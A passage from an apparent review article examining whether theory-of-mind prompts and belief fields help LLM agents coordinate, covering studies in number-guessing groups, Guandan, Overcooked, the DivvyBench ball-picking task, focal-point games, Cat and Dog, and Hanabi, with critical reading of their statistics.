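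Across all groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (*p* = 0.014). That makes sense if a group needs both a shared aim and a division of labour. However, this is a correlation between groups, so it does not show that the instruction produced the useful combination.

The instruction therefore changed what the agents did but did not detectably improve the team's performance. It is still unknown whether the agents' beliefs about each other influenced their guesses, because the experiment never replaced a belief and had the agent guess again.

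A similar instruction also failed to help in Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*. They used the same game and compared groups of 2 to 17 agents with records of human groups. They told agents in groups of two or three to develop a consistent and distinctive role, reacting less to the feedback if the others seemed to overreact and more if they seemed to underreact. They also showed these agents the group's total.

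Groups told to reason about each other needed more rounds in five of six comparisons, which covered three models and two kinds of feedback. With feedback that included the size of the error, for example, DeepSeek-V3 groups went from 8.5 rounds to 10.6. The differences are small compared with the variation between sessions, so the results are better evidence of no benefit than of harm.

In human groups of 10 to 17 people who were told the size of the error, 19% of players kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer people to coordinate. None of the model agents did this, which may have made it harder for them to coordinate. Maini and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B to repeat its previous guess more often. Groups that repeated guesses at an intermediate rate often solved more games than groups that nearly always changed their guesses or nearly always repeated them. In this game,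 then, an agent can help its team by sometimes repeating its guess, which requires no belief about its teammates.

### Whether stronger models gain more

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, with 100 groups per condition. The table shows the share of groups that reached the target.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona plus theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
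| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The effect of the instruction is the difference between the last two columns. With the instruction, the success rate was 2 points higher for the larger Llama model and 4 to 13 points lower for the others. With 100 groups per condition, the standard error of such a difference can reach 7 points, so chance could explain much of this. (The number of runs must have varied a little, because a rate of 5.5% is impossible with exactly 100 groups.) Riedl notes that the three stronger models succeeded more often in both persona conditions than in the plain one. However, two of those three did best with the persona alone.

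Unlike the other models, Qwen3 often reasoned in circles and never produced a guess. Some agents saw that the total was too low when they guessed 8 and too high when they guessed 9. Since guesses must be whole numbers, they concluded that the game was impossible and reread the rules, missing that the other agents' guesses had changed too. Others could not decide between guessing the midpoint and adjusting to the group. Reasoning about the other agents caused a third kind of loop, in which the model made assumptions about their guesses, recognised that it could not know them and started again. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity".

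Riedl reduced the looping by adding a line that told agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once. The line may also have raised Qwen3's success rate because agents that repeat a guess are easier to coordinate with, so its scores are hard to compare with those of the other models.

Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a belief field. Three agents supply food, medicine and security to the districts of a small city. Each district uses 10 units of each resource per turn and loses health when its stocks run low. The team's score is the average health of the districts at the end. The agents take turns and post messages to a shared memory.

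Kostka and Chudziak switched two private fields in the schema on and off, testing agents with neither field, each field alone, and both. In "Beliefs on Others", the agent wrote what it expected its teammates to do. In "Internal Beliefs", it described its picture of the world, which the system translated into logical statements. A solver checked these statements for contradictions. If it found any, the agent received an explanation and could revise its answer, with up to three attempts.

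The solver checks whether beliefs are consistent, but not whether they are true. It can catch an agent that places itself in two districts at once, but not one that wrongly expects the medical agent to go to district 3 if its other statements fit that expectation.

The results varied by model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well in all four versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored low throughout but improved with both fields. Llama 3.1 8B did best with only the field about others and got worse when the checked field was added. Kostka and Chudziak report medians with confidence intervals and ran no formal significance tests, so small differences between versions mean little.

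Their conclusions about model strength are also in tension. They report that the more advanced models sometimes predicted their teammates well and coordinated better, while weaker models often made false predictions that disrupted the team. Yet they conclude that models with less reasoning ability were the ones that tended to benefit. Both could be true if the strong models already played so well that they had little to gain. The agents also announced their planned actions in the shared messages, so a capable model could read a teammate's plans and had less need to infer them.

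An earlier study had more positive results. Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, tested seven models in a Chinese card game for two teams of two. Partners cannot see each other's cards or talk, and a team scores 4 points if its members are the first two players to get rid of all their cards. In the basic version, the model planned directly from the state of the game. In the first-order version, it first inferred what cards and strategies the other players might have. In the second-order version, it also considered what its opponents believed about its intentions.

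Average scores rose for six of the seven models with either first-order or second-order theory of mind. The exception was Baichuan2-13B, whose average fell from 1.12 to 0.85 with first-order reasoning and to 0.94 with second-order reasoning. GPT-4's average rose from 1.26 to 2.17 with second-order reasoning. Against DanZero+, a program trained specifically for the game, its average rose from −2.97 to −0.88 with second-order reasoning but fell slightly, to −3.14, with first-order reasoning alone.

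Yim and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lead to its better use of theory of mind. GPT-4 gained the most (0.91), but ChatGLM3-6B, the model with the lowest scores, gained almost as much (0.80), so the gains don't rise steadily with model strength. Each average comes from 40 games against each of three opponents, and without a measure of spread it is hard to know how many of the smaller differences are real.

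The study is also weak evidence about teamwork, because two of the three players that an agent reasons about are its opponents. Theory of mind improved scores much less than a separately trained program that shortened the list of legal moves, which sometimes exceeded 80, to the five most promising. For GPT-3.5, this program raised the average score from −2.13 to 0.68 without theory of mind, and adding first-order reasoning raised it to 0.98.

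### Teammates who reason to different depths

The finding that agents coordinate better when they reason to compatible depths comes from *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, which fixes how deeply each agent reasons. An agent at depth 0 responds only to the current state of the game. An agent at depth 1 predicts what a depth-0 partner would do and chooses the best response. An agent at depth 2 does the same for a depth-1 partner. In general, with *Q* for the expected value of a pair of actions in state *s*:

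- prediction = the action of a depth-(*k* − 1) partner
- action = the *a* that maximises *Q*(*s*, prediction, *a*)

The simplest task is a game with two options, A and B. Both agents choose at the same time and receive 5 points each if they choose differently, for up to 75 points over 15 rounds. Each agent knows what its partner chose in the previous round. The game starts with both agents on the same option, and we can work out what happens next:

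1. A depth-0 agent picks the opposite of its partner's last choice, so it switches.
2. A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays.
3. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches.

The pair succeeds only if one agent switches and the other stays, so exactly one of them must reason at depth 1. An agent at depth 2 takes the same action as one at depth 0.

Llama 3.3 70B behaved in just this way. The table gives averages over 30 runs for this game and two harder tasks. In the grid task, two agents must get past each other in a narrow space. The other task is Overcooked, played in a symmetrical kitchen that makes coordination harder. Lower times are better, and a failed run counts as the maximum time.

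| Depths of the two agents | Two-option game (points out of 75) | Narrow grid (steps, maximum 30) | Overcooked (steps, maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

So a team's score can depend on how many of its agents have theory of mind, not just on whether any do. In the two-option game, two agents at depth 0 score 0. Giving one of them a module that predicts its partner raises the score to 75, but giving the module to both leaves it at 0. Two agents choosing by coin toss would average 37.5 points, so the pairs that scored 0 did worse than chance.

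A designer who knows the partner's depth can give the agent a compatible depth. If the partner's depth is unknown, the agent has to estimate it. The adaptive agent in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* simulates three possible partners, at depths 0, 1 and 2, and uses each to predict the real partner's next action. It acts on one of the predictions, observes what the partner does and updates its record of which simulated partner's predictions have been right.

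The paper tests two rules for choosing among the predictions. Follow-the-Leader uses the imagined partner with the fewest errors so far, while Hedge picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. All three weights start at 1, and each wrong prediction multiplies that partner's weight by *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37. If only the depth-1 prediction is wrong in the first round, the probabilities for depths 0, 1 and 2 become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The tie between depths 0 and 2 doesn't matter in the two-option game because they predict the same action.

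With a partner of fixed depth, Follow-the-Leader scored 75 points in that game, or 70 when its first assumption was wrong and it lost one round finding that out. Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0 together because they began with the same assumption and revised it in the same way, so they kept colliding. Two Hedge agents averaged 68 because their random choices let them break this pattern.

The benefit was smaller with unfamiliar partners. In the paper's Overcooked tests, which paired different kinds of agents, the adaptive agents took an average of 48 to 49 steps, compared with 56 for an agent fixed at depth 1. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, without an explicit model of its partner's reasoning, also took 49.

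### Which tasks leave room for a gain

The two-option game makes reasoning depth matter as much as possible, because each action by the partner has exactly one good response. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* then tested a three-option version in which any two different choices succeed. For this version, it also raised the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. When agents saw only the partner's last move, mismatched pairs scored 41 to 66 points and matched pairs scored 47 to 74, compared with an average of 50 for random choice. Because the number of options and the temperature changed together, we can't tell which mattered more, but a team has less to gain from matching depths when several responses are good or the partner is erratic.

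This may help explain why the adaptive agent did less well in an outside test. *ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to represent a partner's thoughts as vectors instead of text, and compares this approach with several prompting methods on Qwen3-8B. In three Overcooked kitchens, the untrained agent averaged 94.7 points and the adaptive method 98.9. This improvement is far smaller than the halving of completion times in the original study, which used a larger model at a low temperature and a kitchen designed to be symmetrical.

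Their experiments also include a useful comparison that most of the other studies lack. With self-consistency, the agent reasons three times about its next move and takes the majority answer. This gives it more computation without asking it to think about its partner.

| Task | No added method | Told to reason about the partner | Majority of three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, average score | 94.7 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
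| Negotiation, deals reached | 62% | 68% | 63% |
| Decrypto, team decodes the clues | 10.4% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| Hanabi, score out of 25 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Capturing an adversary | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| Escaping an adversary | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In Overcooked, the extra computation from self-consistency raised the score more than the request to think about the partner did, and it matched the adaptive method to within 0.2 points. In Hanabi and in Decrypto, a game about passing secret clues, the two methods performed about the same. Self-consistency uses three separate answers instead of one answer of equal length, so it is not a true filler control, but these results are a reason to suspect that part of the benefit of theory-of-mind prompts comes from more thinking of any kind. The request did look better in the negotiation and capture tasks, but the capture result comes from six runs, and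 a difference of five or six deals in 100 negotiations could easily be chance.

Telling the agent to reason about its partner had a weak effect in Overcooked because it didn't supply accurate information about the partner, which the model could use well. When Sivakumaran and colleagues gave the agent its partner's actual intention and next action, the average score rose by 23 points, compared with 1.7 points for the instruction to reason about the partner.

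Agents that can talk can also coordinate through messages. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) removed messages, written memory or reasoning from agents running on two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. For both models, coordination fell most without messages. Gemini proposed a joint target in 39% of its messages and assigned an action to a teammate in 41%. The benchmark did not test a belief field, but agents that can agree on who does what probably gain less from guessing at each other's plans. The agents in Riedl's groups could not message each other, and they could infer very little about any particular teammate from feedback about the group's total.

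The results differ most on reasoning depth and model strength. GPT-4 played Guandan best with second-order reasoning, but in the two-option game a depth-2 agent did no better than a depth-0 agent with a depth-0 partner. Both results could hold if the best depth depends on the other players, but the Guandan experiment did not measure how deeply the other players reasoned. The smallest Llama model had its lowest success rate with the instruction in the number game, but its best scores with a field about its teammates in the city task. The city agents could base predictions on their surroundings and each other's messages, while the number game gave a weak model almost no information to use. The difference could also come from the prompts, since one study added an instruction and the other a separate field.

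## Why can predicting a teammate fail when the agents are alike?

Suppose agents A and B in the three-room search are copies of one model, with the same prompt and the same view. A writes "B will take room 2" and goes to room 1 to avoid B. B reasons the same way, writes "A will take room 2" and also goes to room 1. Both predictions are wrong, and the agents search the same room. If each then expects the other to return to room 1, both will go to room 2 and again search the same room.

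If two identical agents choose without randomness and agent A responds to its prediction of B by doing something different, B makes the same choice as A, so the prediction is false. If the task instead rewards the agents for meeting in one room, each does best by going where it expects the other to go, and both predictions come true. Prediction accuracy can therefore depend on the task, even if the model reasons about others equally well in both cases.

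Yuan and colleagues call this problem the symmetry trap. It would explain why pairs of equal depth scored 0 in the two-option game, and why Riedl's guessing groups could swing between sums that were too low and too high. They also point out that randomness only partly solves the problem, because it can help agents divide the work but also separates them when they need to act together.

### How often can identical agents choose differently?

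Suppose two agents each choose one of *K* targets independently, with the same probabilities *p₁*, …, *p_K*. They choose the same target with probability Σ *p_k*². A sum of squares can't be negative, so:

0 ≤ Σ (*p_k* − 1/*K*)² = Σ *p_k*² − 1/*K*

The agents therefore pick different targets with probability at most 1 − 1/*K*, and they reach this limit only if they choose uniformly at random. With three rooms, the limit is 2/3. It holds for every model, prompt and temperature, as long as both agents draw from the same distribution.

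At best, two agents can clear eight targets in four steps, taking two at a time. They choose from eight targets, then six, four and two, so the chance of getting through without a collision is at most:

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

But this is a limit on perfect play. Yuan and colleagues allowed ten steps, so the agents could collide six times and still finish. By the same arithmetic, two agents that pick at random from the remaining targets would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time. So although identical agents can't be certain of avoiding each other, that doesn't explain why a team would often fail with ten steps. If a team does often fail, its agents must keep favouring the same targets.

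The agents in the experiment also had different labels, which means that their distributions could differ. Let δ be the distance between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no target in common. Then:

- P(different targets) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)²/*K*
- P(same target) ≤ 1 − δ

The agents can be certain of dividing the targets only if δ is 1, and of choosing the same target only if δ is 0. A pair that faces both kinds of task has to switch δ between 1 and 0.

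### Five schemas on the same tasks

The experiment, published in September 2026, uses an environment called DivvyBench. Two agents have ten steps to clear eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. At each step, both choose a target simultaneously, without communicating. In one version they must divide the targets, so a target is cleared only if exactly one agent chooses it. In another they must share them, so a target is cleared only if both choose it. A third version has four targets of each kind. The team succeeds only if it clears all eight.

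Every agent ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, at temperature 0.7 and with its reasoning trace switched off. One line in the prompt told each agent whether it was the Leader or the Follower. Otherwise, only the schema varied:

- **ReAct** has the agent reason about the scene and take the most useful action, with no field about its teammate.
- **Theory of mind** is the four-field template described earlier.
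- **ProAgent** and **Hypothetical Minds** add fields for the teammate's intention or for hypotheses about its strategy.
- **Role and task**, which Yuan and colleagues propose as a rival to theory of mind, has no field about what the teammate thinks or will do. In the role field, the agent says whether the agents are working on the same things or each already has its own part. In the task field, it says whether each target needs everyone at once, needs exactly one agent, or has stages to complete in turn.

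The role-and-task prompt also includes instructions for using these answers. If a target requires all the agents, they all take the first such target in a common order. If targets require one agent each, the agents divide the list according to their labels.

Each method was a list of fields that the model filled in during one call. The results therefore test the ideas behind ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds but not the full systems, since ProAgent had a verifier and Hypothetical Minds used several separate calls.

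The table also covers two existing benchmarks, GovSim and Overcooked. DivvyBench figures are the percentage of 150 episodes that succeeded.

| Schema | DivvyBench: divide | DivvyBench: share | DivvyBench: mixed | GovSim: rounds survived | Overcooked: dishes relative to ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 26.5% | 1.00 |
| Theory of mind | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 32.2% | 1.41 |
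| ProAgent | 68.7% | 72.0% | 34.7% | 16.4% | 1.36 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 66.0% | 62.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% | 1.49 |
| Role and task | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 85.2% | 1.67 |

When the agents had to divide the targets, all three schemas that predict the teammate beat ReAct by at least 25 points, so predicting a copy can help. Agents that sample their text don't always make the same prediction, and an agent can avoid a collision even when its prediction is wrong. When the agents had to share the targets, the same three schemas scored 10 to 35 points lower than ReAct. In the mixed version, none of the three beat ReAct.

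Still, 72.7% is well below the 98% that two agents would achieve by picking at random. In the mixed version, agents would succeed about 95% of the time if both took the first listed target that needs both of them, and picked at random once no such targets were left. A few lines of code in the harness could apply this rule. When dividing targets, though, agents using the role-and-task schema wasted only about 15% of their steps, while random picking would waste roughly 30%.

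In GovSim, five agents privately decide how much to take from a common pool of up to 100 units. Whatever they leave doubles, up to the cap, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. The group can sustainably take 50 units per round, or 10 each. Yuan and colleagues removed the usual discussion between rounds. They attribute the early collapses to agents expecting others to take a lot, which gives each agent a reason to take its own share first. But the results with prediction were uneven. ProAgent's pools collapsed sooner than ReAct's, while those of Hypothetical Minds lasted much longer.

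In Overcooked, agents using any of the three predicting schemas delivered clearly more food than ReAct agents, and only modestly less than agents using the role-and-task schema. Unlike in the ball-picking task, the state of the kitchen often shows what each cook should do next. An agent holding a chopped pepper is in a different situation from one with empty hands, even if both run on the same model.

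### When were the predictions right?

The theory-of-mind agents predicted their teammate's target correctly about 92% of the time when they had to share targets, but only about 31% of the time when they had to divide them. ReAct agents shared targets even more successfully without making any predictions, so the team did not need accurate predictions to share targets. In both cases, the agents probably favoured the same ball, usually one near the top of the list.

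The template is meant to improve predictions by having the agent compare its past ones with what the teammate did. In the dividing task, however, accuracy fell from 34.3% on the first step, when there was no history, to 30.5% afterwards. ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds also ended up at about 30%. Correcting a prediction can't help much when the teammate is making the same correction at the same time.

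### Giving theory of mind the same information

The role-and-task schema might do better only because its extra fields supply a useful analysis of the task. To test this, Yuan and colleagues added the same role and task fields, including the instruction to follow a common order, to the theory-of-mind schema. The agent still had to predict its teammate and respond to that prediction.

| Schema | Divide | Share | Mixed | GovSim | Overcooked |
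|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 32.2% | 1.41 |
| Theory of mind with both fields | 88.7% | 68.7% | 78.7% | 39.1% | 1.66 |
| Role and task | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 85.2% | 1.67 |

The added fields helped a lot with dividing targets and the mixed version, and they closed the gap in Overcooked. But they made sharing worse, and most pools in GovSim still collapsed early. Yuan and colleagues argue that the fields can influence the action only through the prediction. Two agents that both read "take the first heavy ball on the list" will meet if they follow it, but if each goes where it expects the other to go, they meet only when their predictions happen to agree.

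That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction, because the combined prompt contains two instructions that can conflict, one to follow the common order and one to respond to the predicted action. Another version could have kept the role-and-task instruction for choosing the action and added a prediction that the agent was free to ignore. If that version did well, the harm would come from the instruction to respond to the prediction, and a belief field could be safe as long as it didn't determine the action.

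The comparison also favours the role-and-task schema in other ways. The same researchers designed the schema and DivvyBench, and two of the schema's three categories match the benchmark's two kinds of target. The schema's prompt contains a general solution to the puzzle, which the theory-of-mind prompt lacked until the researchers added it. This solution depends on the labels, because the copies divide the work by applying a rule to a fixed difference between them. When identical descriptions replaced Leader and Follower, at temperature 0, agents using the schema successfully divided the targets in 0.7% of episodes. Numbering the agents raised this to 92.7%, and the Leader and Follower labels raised it to 100%.

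### Other models, mixed teams and different views

Yuan and colleagues repeated the DivvyBench comparison on three more models. With the role-and-task schema, all three succeeded in at least 96% of episodes in every version. The effect of predicting the teammate was much less stable.

| Model | Divide: ReAct | Divide: theory of mind | Share: ReAct | Share: theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
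| Gemma-4-26B | 48.7% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.7% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.3% | 60.0% | 70.7% | 71.3% |

Theory of mind reduced success at sharing only on the original model. On GPT-OSS-20B, prediction instead helped the agents share and slightly hurt them when they had to divide, so the claim that it helps with dividing and harms sharing doesn't hold across models. The more general claim that copies can't rely on predicting each other does hold up, since every theory-of-mind team fell well short in at least one version.

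Teams did better when their agents reasoned differently. Two theory-of-mind agents on the original model successfully divided targets in 72.7% of episodes, and two ReAct agents did so in 40.7%. A ReAct Leader with a theory-of-mind Follower succeeded in 97.3%. This fits the earlier results on reasoning depth, in which a pair succeeded when one agent anticipated a partner that did not anticipate it. But a theory-of-mind Leader with a ReAct Follower succeeded in 74.0%, so it also mattered which agent made the prediction.

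Using a different model as the partner can have a similar effect because a different partner is easier to avoid, but it still has to be competent. Theory-of-mind agents averaged 71.1% across the three versions when paired with a copy of themselves and 83.8% when paired with Gemma-4-26B. With the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, the average fell to 66.2%.

The agents also stop behaving alike if they see the scene differently. When Yuan and colleagues showed the second agent the same balls in a shuffled order, theory-of-mind teams succeeded at dividing them in 92.0% of episodes and at sharing them in none. Apparently each agent chose something near the top of its own list. Teams using the role-and-task schema still succeeded at sharing in 92.0% of episodes, mostly because the agents sorted the names alphabetically, which gave them a common order. Agents in many real teams have different views of their task,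 like the search-and-rescue agents in separate rooms, so they are less likely to collide by making the same choice but more likely to miss each other when they need to meet.

Predicting teammates one by one also becomes harder as the team grows. In GovSim with 100 agents, agents using the Hypothetical Minds schema tried to predict 92 of their 99 teammates, and 48% of their decisions were lost because the output was too long or the harness couldn't read it.

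### When it helps to be alike

Being alike helps when two agents need to make the same choice. People often do this by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone, such as the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and language models find and avoid focal points. In the study, 301 people and 16 models named things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, while others also had to match or differ from a partner they couldn't talk to. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of a model, gave the same answer.

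| Instruction | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

The models adjusted their answers in the right direction, so they weren't just repeating their favourites. They often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure to differ, but copies still chose the same answer more than a quarter of the time. That rate ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B, which barely reacted to the instruction. Copies differed more often when Ballestero and colleagues had them write a long list of answers and pick one at random. A higher temperature also helped them differ but made them worse at matching.

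The same paper's theory also shows that an agent that picks uniformly from *K* options will differ from its partner with probability exactly 1 − 1/*K*, whatever the partner does. Either agent can therefore guarantee the best result two identical agents can achieve, without any belief about the other. With 26 letters to choose from, that is about 96%.

More reasoning does not reliably lead models to a better focal point. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice matching questions that earlier researchers had used with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the main comparison, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Raising the reasoning level of GPT-oss-120B did not improve its coordination. Its rationales grew more elaborate and often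 ended with the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the lists.

The wording of the request mattered more. Asking the models for the option most salient to humans had little effect, but when asked for the most culturally relevant option, they matched or outperformed people. Two agents may find it easier to apply a specific criterion in the same way than a general instruction to guess what stands out. In DivvyBench, a focal-point prompt taken from this work reduced success at sharing targets to 42.0%, compared with 96.7% for ReAct. None of the eight coloured balls stands out much, so agents asked to find one that does may choose different balls.

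Agents built on different models have less similarity to rely on when predicting each other. *Can LLMs Coordinate?* informally tested five reasoning models from 2025. The best of them, GPT-5, gave the same answer as an average of 1.84 of the other four models per prompt. All five chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, but Grok 4 answered "Grok" when the prompt was "An AI model".

Thinking about a partner can help an agent find a focal point when the partner knows something different. For *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which each agent has a profession and both must pick the same word from a list of four. Two of the words each suit one profession, a third loosely suits both, and the fourth is a common word unrelated to either. If neither agent knows the other's profession, the common word is the sensible choice, because the partner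 has no reason to think of the others.

Most of the 14 models almost never found it without a prompt to reflect on what their partner knew. With that prompt, most succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which coordinated almost perfectly when at least one agent knew the other's profession, struggled here without the prompt. The weaker models often reflected on their partner but got its knowledge wrong, typically by confusing what they knew with what both agents knew. They misjudged a partner in a different position, which is a different failure from two copies mirroring each other.

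### Telling an agent that its partner is a copy

An agent that knows its partner is a copy has, in principle, an easy way to coordinate. It can do whatever seems natural and trust that the same thing will seem natural to its partner. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. Alice can remove the wall for 5 points, which leaves the team with a sure 5. She can also switch on a light for free. The team would earn 10 every time if both players took the light to mean "cat", but it could just as well mean "dog", and they can't discuss it beforehand. (Either player can also end the game for a small reward.)

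Playing as Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical instance. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. When two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, were told the same thing, the rate at which they removed the wall after seeing a dog fell from more than 95% to about half. As Bob, they also guessed more often instead of taking the small safe reward.

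The agents acted as if a natural code existed, but their own choices did not follow one. A likely reason is that copies of the same model see different things in this game and so reason differently. Alice can conclude that the light obviously means "cat" when it sees a cat and "dog" when it sees a dog, but Bob sees neither animal. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it could coordinate with itself but not with GPT-5.2, which read the light as "dog". Hayler and colleagues note that such failures could come from poor reasoning about the partner or from not noticing that no code exists, and that their experiments can't distinguish between the two.

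Ballestero and colleagues also told models that they were playing with a copy. This changed what the models wrote about their partner but had little effect on how often their answers matched. In Cat and Dog, telling the agents that their partner was a copy encouraged them to give up a safe option. The two results are compatible because naming a colour involves no safe option to give up.

A rule about conventions worked better than information about the partner. Hayler and colleagues told agents to reject any action that relied on a convention whose opposite would work just as well. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then removed the wall every time. But in a similar game with ten rounds, which gave players time to establish a code, the same rule kept them from trying to, and Grok's average score fell from 95.8 to 50. In Yuan and colleagues' GovSim tests, teams with this rule survived 59.2% of the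 rounds, longer than teams with any of the schemas for predicting other agents.

Newer models and more reasoning have had mixed effects in Cat and Dog. Without being told anything about its partner, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. With GPT-5 mini, higher effort reduced the average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because the model more often imagined a shared code and assumed its partner would use it too.

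## Do agents that state more accurate beliefs play better together?

In Hanabi and Among Us, models that state more accurate beliefs tend to score higher or win more. But accurate beliefs don't guarantee good teamwork. In DivvyBench, the theory-of-mind agents that had to share targets usually predicted each other correctly, yet agents that made no predictions did better. It is much harder to tell whether accuracy causes success, and the answer depends partly on what counts as accurate.

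### Three ways to score a stated belief

If the software running a game knows the truth, such as which players are secretly traitors, researchers can compare the agent's belief with it. For beliefs stated as probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance from the truth. Let *b_j* be the agent's probability that player *j* is a traitor, and let *y_j* be 1 if that is true and 0 if not. With *n* players in the game:

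*C* = Σ (*b_j* − *y_j*)² / (*n* − 1)

Suppose one of four other players is a traitor. An agent that assigns the traitor a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each gets a score *C* of 0.03, where 0 is perfect. An agent that knows nothing and assigns everyone 0.25 gets 0.19. If a researcher reports 1 − *C* as "skill", the ignorant agent gets 0.81, so these numbers mean little without a baseline. An agent that draws a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence also gets a worse score.

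A teammate's actual beliefs are harder to determine than the state of the game. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) avoided this problem by having language models play hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read at every step.

Researchers can also check a prediction against what the teammate did next, without knowing what it was thinking. But an agent can predict well by expecting its teammate to repeat its most common move, without understanding why the teammate makes it. A single action is also a noisy test, because if the teammate chooses randomly between two rooms, even the best guess will be wrong half the time on average.

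When beliefs are free text, a judge model can compare what two agents wrote, such as one agent's reason for a message and the other's interpretation of it. This measures whether the agents agree, but they can agree on something vague or mistaken. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) avoids judging free text by using 198 multiple-choice questions about 66 game situations. A third of the questions are about what the partner intends or needs. Such questions test what a model can work out when asked, which may differ from what it would write during a game.

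### Explaining hints in Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards but their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Discarding regains a token, and the third wrongly played card ends the game. Hints are scarce and carry little information, so the receiver has to infer why the teammate gave them. For example, "this card is yellow" could mean "play it now" or "don't discard it".

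In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had each of 14 models play 30 to 50 games in a team of five copies of itself. For each hint, the agents wrote three statements: the hinter's rationale, the receiver's interpretation of it (first-order), and the hinter's prediction of that interpretation (second-order). A judge model scored how well the interpretation matched the rationale and how well the prediction matched the interpretation.

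Across the 14 models, the average game score correlated with the first-order score at *r* = 0.76 and with the second-order score at *r* = 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret you. But with only 14 models, the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (roughly 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.85, respectively), so the evidence for that ranking is weak.

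Some models also had similar belief scores and very different results. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Model | First-order | Second-order | Game score | Rounds played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.5 | 53.1 | 4.1 | 12 |
| Qwen3 30B | 72.6 | 54.5 | 19.6 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7 | 69.8 | 7.2 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.1 | 68.3 | 30.0 | 26 |

Qwen3 30B scored almost five times as much as Llama 3.1 70B, although the judge rated their beliefs as equally good. The Llama team's games were less than half as long, probably because it ran out of lives. A team can lose a life even when the judge awards full marks, because the hinter may wrongly think a card is playable and the receiver may correctly infer "play this card".

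The scored sentences cannot have guided the actions either, because they come after the action in the JSON. But the prompt includes instructions to reason freely before writing the JSON and, for players who have received a hint, to base their decision on what it meant. A correct interpretation could therefore have influenced the action through that earlier reasoning.

### Finding the impostor in Among Us

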